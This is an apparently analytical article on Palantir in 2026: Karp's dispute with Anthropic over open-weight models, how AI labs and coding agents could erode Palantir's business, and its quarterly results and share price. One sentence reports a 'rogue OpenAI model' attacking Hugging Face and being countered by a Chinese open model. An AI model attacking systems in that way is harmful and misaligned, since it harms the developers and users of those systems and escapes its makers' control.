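In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against such models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

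Other open models were catching up too. NDTV cited a study by the UK's AI Security Institute that found the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at around six to ten months.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios noted that companies with closed models stand to benefit if their open competitors face more scrutiny. Sacks argued that this could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies.

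Two days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. More than 50 companies backed it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, Axios reported. OpenAI publishes two open-weight models and could oppose broad restrictions on the technology while still warning about its risks, so its signature wasn't necessarily a reversal.

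Karp defended open models on Fox Business on 27 July. He said he was "not anti-Anthropic" but that companies that want to win "have to compete on the battlefield". He argued that nobody could claim America had the best products if Washington stopped American businesses from using certain models that foreign companies could still use. He called this "complete insanity", according to Fox Business' *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*.

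Karp also said that Palantir could get "the best performance in the world" from American open-weight models on American chips. He gave no evidence in the remarks Fox Business quoted, and Chinese models dominated the open-weight field at the time. His newest product used Nvidia's Nemotron, which a ban on Chinese models would not have affected and might have helped, so he wasn't simply defending that product on this point. Palantir does benefit, however, whenever its customers have more good, cheap models to choose from.

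A few hours later Anthropic published a post in which Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also agreed with Karp's practical objection, writing that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about hostile governments or criminals.

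Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wanted the tests because developers cannot withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, and monitoring how people use them is very hard.

Amodei mainly disagreed with the letter over whether wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought biology might favour the attacker. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deliver even in the best case. Fox Business mentioned a cybersecurity case that supports the letter, in which a Chinese open-weight model helped counter an attack by a rogue OpenAI model on Hugging Face, a site where developers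 share models. Both views could be right, since patching software is much faster than vaccinating a country. Amodei wanted testing to settle such questions before models were released.

Testing would affect Karp's plans more than the ban Amodei rejected. If a future Nemotron were capable enough to need testing, Nvidia might have to delay it or hold it back, and Palantir's government customers would wait. Critics point out that large labs already have the lawyers and staff to get through a review. Amodei welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, but an exemption wouldn't help a company trying to release a strong open model.

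Amodei partly conceded Karp's original complaint. He agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers greater control, but he wrote nothing about token prices or customers' know-how.

Anthropic was slightly less isolated than the letter made it look. The next day, it joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies in asking the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Willison later put the number of signers at 1,324.

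### Karp from August to November

Karp returned to CNBC in August and accused the labs of trying to "drug addict us to a future they … believe they control". In June he had compared heavy token use to a pornography addiction, but now he blamed the people selling the tokens. He said he had spent a lot of time with Amodei and Anthropic's staff, and that they wanted people to accept a future in which there are no property, profits or jobs and America's adversaries win. This was an uncharitable account of their views. Amodei does warn about job losses, but his July post was largely about stopping adversaries from winning.

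Palantir was meanwhile using the argument to sell its products. Its second-quarter revenue rose 93% from a year earlier to $1.9 billion, and it raised its full-year forecast to about $8.15 billion. On the earnings call, Ryan Taylor, its chief revenue and legal officer, partly credited businesses' demand for AI sovereignty for the growth, according to CX Today's *Palantir Says Sovereign AI Demand Is Climbing as Enterprises Fear Lock-In*. The quarter ended the day before Karp's interview, so the interview can't have caused the growth.

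Taylor defined sovereignty as "owning the operational definition of the data, logic, actions, and security of their enterprise". Palantir had also stressed control of a model's weights in its June post. Taylor's list closely matches what Palantir's ontology and its permissions cover. A company could rent Claude through AIP and still count as sovereign under this definition. That suits Palantir, but the definition is also more realistic for customers who will never train a model.

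In mid-August Amodei replied to another critic, the investor Gavin Baker, with a long post on X, where he rarely writes. Baker had criticised Anthropic on *All-In*. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei defended Anthropic's approach to regulation and its habit of talking about AI's risks. Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. In July Amodei had proposed an agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release.

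In September an Anthropic employee resigned with a warning about AI and human extinction, and the risk dominated the news. On 17 September Karp suggested to CNBC that such warnings had a commercial motive. He suggested that labs like Anthropic want the government to limit their liability if their models cause harm or use data absorbed from private companies, and that this could happen only through nationalisation. Novak (2026), in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, called the performance "characteristically bizarre" but thought Karp made some sense on this point.

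A lab would certainly like to limit its liability, but the warnings are a strange way to do it because they also invite lawsuits and regulation. Amodei hadn't asked for a liability cap in his July post. A cap doesn't require nationalisation either. American law has limited the liability of nuclear power companies since 1957, and most of them are privately owned.

Within a week, Karp had extended the argument to predict that OpenAI would never sell shares to the public, mainly because of the liability it carries, according to *Palantir CEO Alex Karp reckons OpenAI will never IPO* (Amir, 2026). Large potential liabilities don't usually prevent a company from listing if it discloses them and investors accept the price. Anthropic, which faces many of the same risks, published its prospectus in October.

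Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, was more conciliatory. Two years after the partnership that put Claude on classified networks, he told the technology newsletter Stratechery that he didn't regret working with Anthropic and that Palantir still worked with both labs. Constantin (2026) reported his remarks on 1 November in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*.

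Karp sounded much less flexible the next day, when Palantir published its third-quarter results. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp* (2026) quotes him as saying that sovereign AI was dividing institutions into "haves and have nots" more dramatically than anything he had seen in 30 years of business, and that every government and company was being forced into one group or the other. In July he had accepted that a company could use a closed model safely if the lab answered its questions, which allowed for many cases between those two groups.

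He also called the moment "purpose-built for Palantir" and credited AIP's "ontologized, fine-tuned open-weight models", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026). AIP still offered OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models.

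## Whether the labs threaten Palantir's business

Palantir may have more to lose to OpenAI and Anthropic than most of the businesses Karp claimed to speak for. Kahn made this argument in Fortune on 7 July. He thought companies such as Boeing had little to fear, because no lab was going to enter their industries, but that a few companies, including Palantir, did have reason to worry.

The paragraphs under that subheading are about Figma, Cursor and the drug industry, and Kahn never explains how a lab would take business from Palantir. Investors had been arguing since at least April that the labs could do so, and their case is stronger than anything in his article. Kahn did pass on a theory from an unnamed friend in finance about why Karp was so angry.

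### The share-offering theory

Kahn's friend suggested that the labs' plans to sell shares to the public bothered Karp more than how they do business. Kahn expected heavy demand for those shares. Large investors might have to sell other technology shares to pay for them, and Palantir's would be an obvious choice.

Many funds keep nearly all their money invested, so they have to sell old shares to buy new ones. A fund might have $4 billion in technology companies, including $200 million in Palantir. To buy $400 million of OpenAI and Anthropic shares without putting more into technology overall, it would have to sell a tenth of what it holds, including $20 million of Palantir if it sold evenly. If many funds did this within a few weeks, Palantir's price would probably fall even though nothing about its business had changed. Some investors could sell their whole Palantir holding rather than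 a tenth, because they presumably bought it as one of the few ways to own a fast-growing AI software company.

The mechanism is real, but the rest of the theory is conjecture. Kahn didn't cite any investor who planned to sell Palantir for this reason, or anything Karp had said about the offerings. The friend also applied the theory to Satya Nadella, but it fits him badly because Microsoft has invested in both labs and would gain if their shares sold at a high price.

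Fortune gave a simpler motive in August. It reported that Palantir's shares had been under pressure for a year because investors worried that businesses would replace its services with off-the-shelf models from the labs, and that Palantir had "gone on the offensive" in response. This is also a reporter's interpretation, but it fits the timing better. Three weeks before the July interview, CNBC's Sara Eisen had told Karp that Wall Street's biggest question about Palantir was whether the labs' models would replace its services.

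### How a lab could take Palantir's business

Coding agents make it cheaper for a large company to build for itself what it would otherwise buy from Palantir.

In November Palantir told analysts that an industrial materials company had moved from a pilot of nearly $3 million to a contract worth $29 million a year, according to 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a machine-made transcript. For $29 million a year, that company could employ about 133 software engineers at $200,000 each and give each one $18,000 of tokens, the most Uber allows for coding agents. He and colleagues studied a firm with unusually favourable conditions, where agents eventually doubled engineers' output. With the same gain, the 133 engineers would do the work of 266.

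That is a lot of engineering for one company's internal software. A materials company might struggle to hire the engineers and would have to maintain whatever they built for years, so buying from Palantir may still be sensible. But Palantir can lose revenue even if the customer never builds anything, because a customer with a credible plan to build in-house can negotiate a lower price when it renews. Palantir's engineers can use coding agents too, so its costs should also fall. The agents are probably a more immediate threat to Palantir's prices than to its number of customers.

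The labs can also sell the surrounding software themselves. OpenAI has done so with Frontier since February, and since May both labs have had companies that send engineers to install such systems. Because a lab earns money on tokens whenever a customer's agents run, it could sell the software cheaply, or give it away, and make the money back on usage. Palantir can't do that with models it has to buy.

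Palantir also depends on these competitors for models, though it could probably survive a price rise. For example, if a customer paid $10 million a year for an application and $1 million of that covered the model, a doubling of the lab's price would leave Palantir and the customer to cover another $1 million between them, or 10% of the bill.

Losing access to the best model would be worse. A lab could give its own engineers a new model months before letting Palantir offer it, and customers would notice the difference on hard tasks. Anthropic's standard terms ban customers from using its service to build competing products. That ban could more plausibly be applied to AIP as Anthropic launches more business tools, though Palantir presumably has its own negotiated terms. Neither lab appears to have tried any of this by November, when Palantir still offered dozens of their models. The US government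 caused the interruptions to Claude in 2026.

### Michael Burry's bet

The best-known investor to make this case was Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before the 2008 financial crisis. On 8 April he wrote on X that "Anthropic is eating Palantir's lunch", then deleted the post. Palantir's shares fell more than 13% in five days, Moneywise reported. They recovered slightly on 10 April, when President Trump praised the company on Truth Social.

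Burry published his position the same day. He held put options, some giving him the right to sell Palantir shares at $100 until 19 December 2026 and others at $50 until 17 June 2027, according to Quartz's *Burry says Palantir stock is worth "well under $50"* (2026). At expiry, the $100 options would be worth $20 a share if Palantir traded at $80, and nothing if it traded above $100. Burry valued the company at "well under $50" a share, about 60% below the price that day, and said he wasn't selling the options.

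The options that expire in 2027 cover about five million shares, according to Quartz (2026), citing Benzinga. They would let him sell those shares at $50 each, for a total of about $250 million. He will have paid only a fraction of that for the options, and the most he can lose is what he paid.

Palantir puts engineers in customers' offices, sometimes for months, and classes this work as professional services in its annual filing. Burry concluded from this that customers are largely paying for human labour. By contrast, companies can add Anthropic's API to their existing software without anyone visiting. "PLTR can have government, which is low margin and small," he wrote, using Palantir's stock symbol.

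Parts of this argument now look weaker. Less than a month later, Anthropic announced its own company to send engineers into customers' organisations, so some customers evidently need more than access to an API. Palantir's accounts also don't resemble those of a business that rents out staff. In the second quarter it made a net profit of roughly $1.1 billion on revenue of $1.94 billion, Fortune reported, a margin that hardly any consulting firm could approach. Its US government revenue had reached $953 million a quarter by the autumn.

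The same Quartz article also cites spending data showing that companies choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI for the first time pick Anthropic about seven times out of ten. The data doesn't show anyone choosing Anthropic over Palantir.

Burry makes his better argument in an essay that Oninvest's *A naked king in an AI world* summarises. He calls the ontology "just an integration layer" that may prove redundant, or that customers could copy in-house over time. Coding agents make that more plausible each year. He also argues that Palantir is promising to scale a technology that it doesn't own and whose reasoning has proved "systematically unreliable".

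These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If models are unreliable, companies need more of the permissions, checks and staged actions that Palantir sells around them. If models become reliable enough that companies can connect them to their own systems with little help, the technology isn't the failure he describes. Burry could reply that Palantir's shares fall either way, because investors lose faith in AI in the first case and Palantir loses customers in the second. That is a coherent bet against an expensive share, but only in the second case do the labs take Palantir's business.

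### Palantir's answer

Palantir replies that the model is the replaceable part. AIP's customers can already choose among models from several labs, so a lab that raised its prices too far would push them towards another. Palantir's chief revenue officer, Ryan Taylor, told analysts in November that the company had led the way two years earlier with its "commoditized cognition" thesis, according to 6ix. The phrase means that intelligence becomes an ordinary good that many suppliers sell at a low price.

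In July, Karp gave no evidence that open-weight models could match the labs' best ones. By November, Palantir had examples from named organisations. Taylor said that L3Harris, a defence contractor, had fine-tuned open models on its own data and in less than 48 hours had one that beat the frontier model it had been using. In preliminary results, costs were 95% lower. Nvidia reported that further training had made its smallest, most efficient model outperform its largest by a wide margin, and that it could repeat the training on a single chip in a couple of hours.

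Taylor also said that McCarthy, a construction company, would save 30,000 hours a year by using a further-trained Nemotron to turn project requirements into contract language. At 2,000 hours a year per employee, that is the work of about 15 people.

These examples come from a sales pitch to investors, and Nvidia is Palantir's partner. The L3Harris result is preliminary, and Taylor didn't name the task or the frontier model. The McCarthy figure is a forecast. The results are still believable for narrow, repetitive work, but they don't show that a company could do without the labs altogether.

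Nvidia added that it had to build its workflows in Palantir before it could start the training. Training a model on a company's decisions requires a record of those decisions, which the ontology keeps. If more companies train their own models, Palantir could become more useful to them while the labs become less useful.

For government work, Palantir has accredited hosting and the Maven contract, neither of which a coding agent can produce. Anthropic, the lab Burry named, can't take much of that business while it remains shut out of Pentagon systems. But competitors can work toward accreditation too, which could narrow Palantir's lead.

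### What Karp gains from interchangeable models

A working system needs both a model and the software around it, and whoever sells the scarcer of the two can charge more. Suppose such a system is worth $10 million a year to the manufacturer with the late shipment. Running the model costs $0.5 million, and providing the software and engineers costs $2 million.

| Situation | Price of the model | Price of the software and engineers | Left for the manufacturer |
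|---|---|---|---|
| Only one lab's model is good enough, and many companies sell the software | Up to $8 million | About $2 million | Perhaps very little |
| Many models are good enough, and only Palantir's software is | About $0.5 million | Up to $9.5 million | Perhaps very little |
| Many good suppliers of both | About $0.5 million | About $2 million | About $7.5 million |

Real prices fall somewhere between these extremes. Karp wants models to be plentiful and Palantir's ontology to be scarce, while the labs want the reverse. Customers therefore have good reason to discount what each side tells them about where the value lies. These interests also explain why Karp could attack the labs on television while selling their models.

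Interchangeable models would make Palantir less dependent on the labs, but they could also hurt it in two ways. First, cheap models that are good at contract clauses may also be good at writing software, and a customer could then use them to build its own version of AIP instead of paying for Palantir's. Second, if the labs can no longer charge much for a model, they have more reason to look for profit in the software and services around it. Their deployment companies may be an early sign of that.

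The manufacturer does best in the last row of the table. To achieve that result, it has to follow Palantir's advice not to depend on one supplier, and avoid depending on Palantir too.

### Three quarters of results

Palantir's growth sped up during 2026, when it should have slowed if the labs were already taking the company's commercial customers. The first-quarter figures come from Palantir's own release (Palantir, 2026), the second-quarter figures from *Palantir's revenue almost doubled as AI demand surged* (Tolomia, 2026), and the third-quarter figures from *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The first quarter's US commercial revenue is an estimate based on a growth rate in Futurum Group's *Palantir Q2 FY 2026 Earnings Surge on US Commercial AI Demand*.

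| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.63 billion | $1.94 billion | $2.31 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 85% | 93% | 96% |
| US commercial revenue | About $597 million | $764 million | $984 million |
| Forecast growth in revenue for 2026 | 71% | 82% | 91% |
| Forecast growth in US commercial revenue for 2026 | 120% | At least 134% | 143% |

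US commercial revenue grew by 149% in the second quarter and 148% in the third, when it passed US government revenue for the first time. Palantir forecast that growth would slow to about 88% in the fourth quarter. That is probably cautious, since third-quarter revenue was about 7% above the company's forecast.

The business also needs little capital spending. The Information reported that Palantir's operations generated $2.1 billion in cash in the first half of the year, while it spent $22 million on equipment and other capital. Palantir doesn't need data centres to train models, because the labs pay for those. Its profits therefore depend partly on other companies continuing to spend huge sums on models and selling access to them at prices Palantir's customers can afford.

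Palantir had 1,049 customers at the end of June, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Most of its growth seems to come from customers spending more. Taylor said that the average American commercial customer had paid 88% more over the previous 12 months than over the 12 months before that. If those customers' total spending grew by about 143%, the rate Palantir forecasts for the year, their number rose by only about 30%.

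Rising spending by existing customers is good evidence that they find the software useful, and it suggests they aren't quietly building replacements. Taylor gave several examples besides the materials company. In one, a home appliance maker went from a $1 million pilot to a contract worth $3 million a year within one quarter, and to $15 million in the next. Taylor had reason to choose successes, and he gave no figure for pilots that didn't lead to contracts.

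The growth also leaves Palantir dependent on a small group of customers. Its 20 largest paid an average of $146 million each over the past year, about $2.9 billion in total, or roughly 40% of its revenue. Any commercial customers among them probably have more engineers than Palantir's other commercial customers, and more to gain from building their own software.

The growth came overwhelmingly from the United States. *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report by 金融界 on the November call, puts worldwide commercial revenue at $1.168 billion. Subtracting American revenue leaves $184 million, only about a fifth more than a year earlier. Palantir uses sovereignty as a selling point, but its commercial business grew slowly in the countries that worry most about depending on American suppliers. The labs are American too, so they may have no advantage there on sovereignty.

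Slowing growth in the value of new contracts supports the sceptics. In the second quarter Palantir signed US commercial contracts worth $2.13 billion, 153% more than a year earlier, Quartr reported. In the third it signed about $1.5 billion, up only 11%. MarketWatch's *Here's why Palantir's stock is down despite a 'bombastic' quarter* (2026) reported that this slowdown gave some Wall Street analysts pause.

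Growth dropped partly because the year-earlier figure was much larger. These growth rates imply that Palantir signed about $840 million of such contracts in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.35 billion in the third. But new contracts also fell by about 30% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Large contracts arrive irregularly, so one weak quarter may mean nothing. Palantir still signed about $1.50 of new US commercial business for every dollar of such revenue it reported, down from $2.80 the quarter before. If that ratio kept falling, revenue growth would eventually slow.

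### The share price through the autumn

Palantir's shares did much worse than its business in the first half of the year. They fell about 7% in May after the company beat quarterly expectations, and by early August they were down roughly 30% since January, according to Fortune. They then rose more than 14% in after-hours trading on the second-quarter results.

Palantir was worth roughly $340 billion at the closing price on the day of Karp's July interview, based on the 2.7 billion or so shares implied by its second-quarter profit and earnings per share. By 2 November it was worth about $430 billion, Gerut reported, an increase of about a quarter.

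It gained that much despite a sell-off in technology shares in late October. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had their worst day ever, and Intel lost about 29% in a week. Gerut attributed the sell-off to investors' fears that spending on AI was running far ahead of returns. Palantir spends very little on AI infrastructure, so that fear applies to it less directly. When it published its third-quarter results, its shares rose about 1.5% after hours and then fell 3.6%. Ryan Lee of the fund company Direxion told clients that the stock had been "priced to perfection", according to MarketWatch.

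This evidence offers little support for the share-offering theory. Anthropic published its prospectus in October, so investors who wanted its shares had good reason to start raising money around then. Technology shares fell that month, but reports attributed the fall to spending, and Palantir was still worth more than in July. The theory could still prove right, because the heaviest selling might come only when the new shares reach the market. OpenAI's offering was less certain, and Karp had predicted in September that it would never happen.

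Burry's shorter-term bet also looked poor by then. Palantir was valued at $430 billion, so its shares would have had to fall by more than a third in under seven weeks for his $100 options to be worth anything at expiry. He may have sold them earlier at a profit, and his other options run until June 2027.

### Why fast growth doesn't settle the question

Palantir's 2026 revenue largely reflects decisions customers made before the labs became serious competitors for this work. A large company that signed with Palantir in 2025 was very unlikely to replace the software a few months later. The first real test will be how many customers renew, and at what price, once they've had a year or two to look at the alternatives.

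The market is also growing so quickly that Palantir can lose market share and still double in size. Between the first quarter and the third, Anthropic's revenue went from about three times Palantir's to more than seven times. Much of that money pays for computing, and some of it comes from uses that don't interest Palantir. But if businesses are spending far more on AI, Palantir's growth alone can't show whether it is winning the work that it and the labs both want.

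Coding agents could take longer still to affect Palantir's results. Before dropping Palantir, a customer would have to decide to build its own system, hire people, connect its data and trust the result. Palantir's revenue might look excellent for most of that time.

A threat to Palantir's share price is also different from a threat to its business. In November, when Palantir was worth $430 billion, investors were paying about 50 times the revenue it expects for 2026. If the company matured and investors valued it at ten times revenue, which would still be generous, it would need $43 billion of revenue to be worth as much as it was in November. That would take four years of 50% annual growth. If the labs only forced Palantir to charge less, the company could remain large and profitable while its shareholders lost a lot of money.

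Karp wrote in his November letter to investors that every industry, from banks to law firms, "will either be remade or set briskly aside", Gerut reported. That would include software, and Palantir's customers now have access to much the same coding agents as Palantir.
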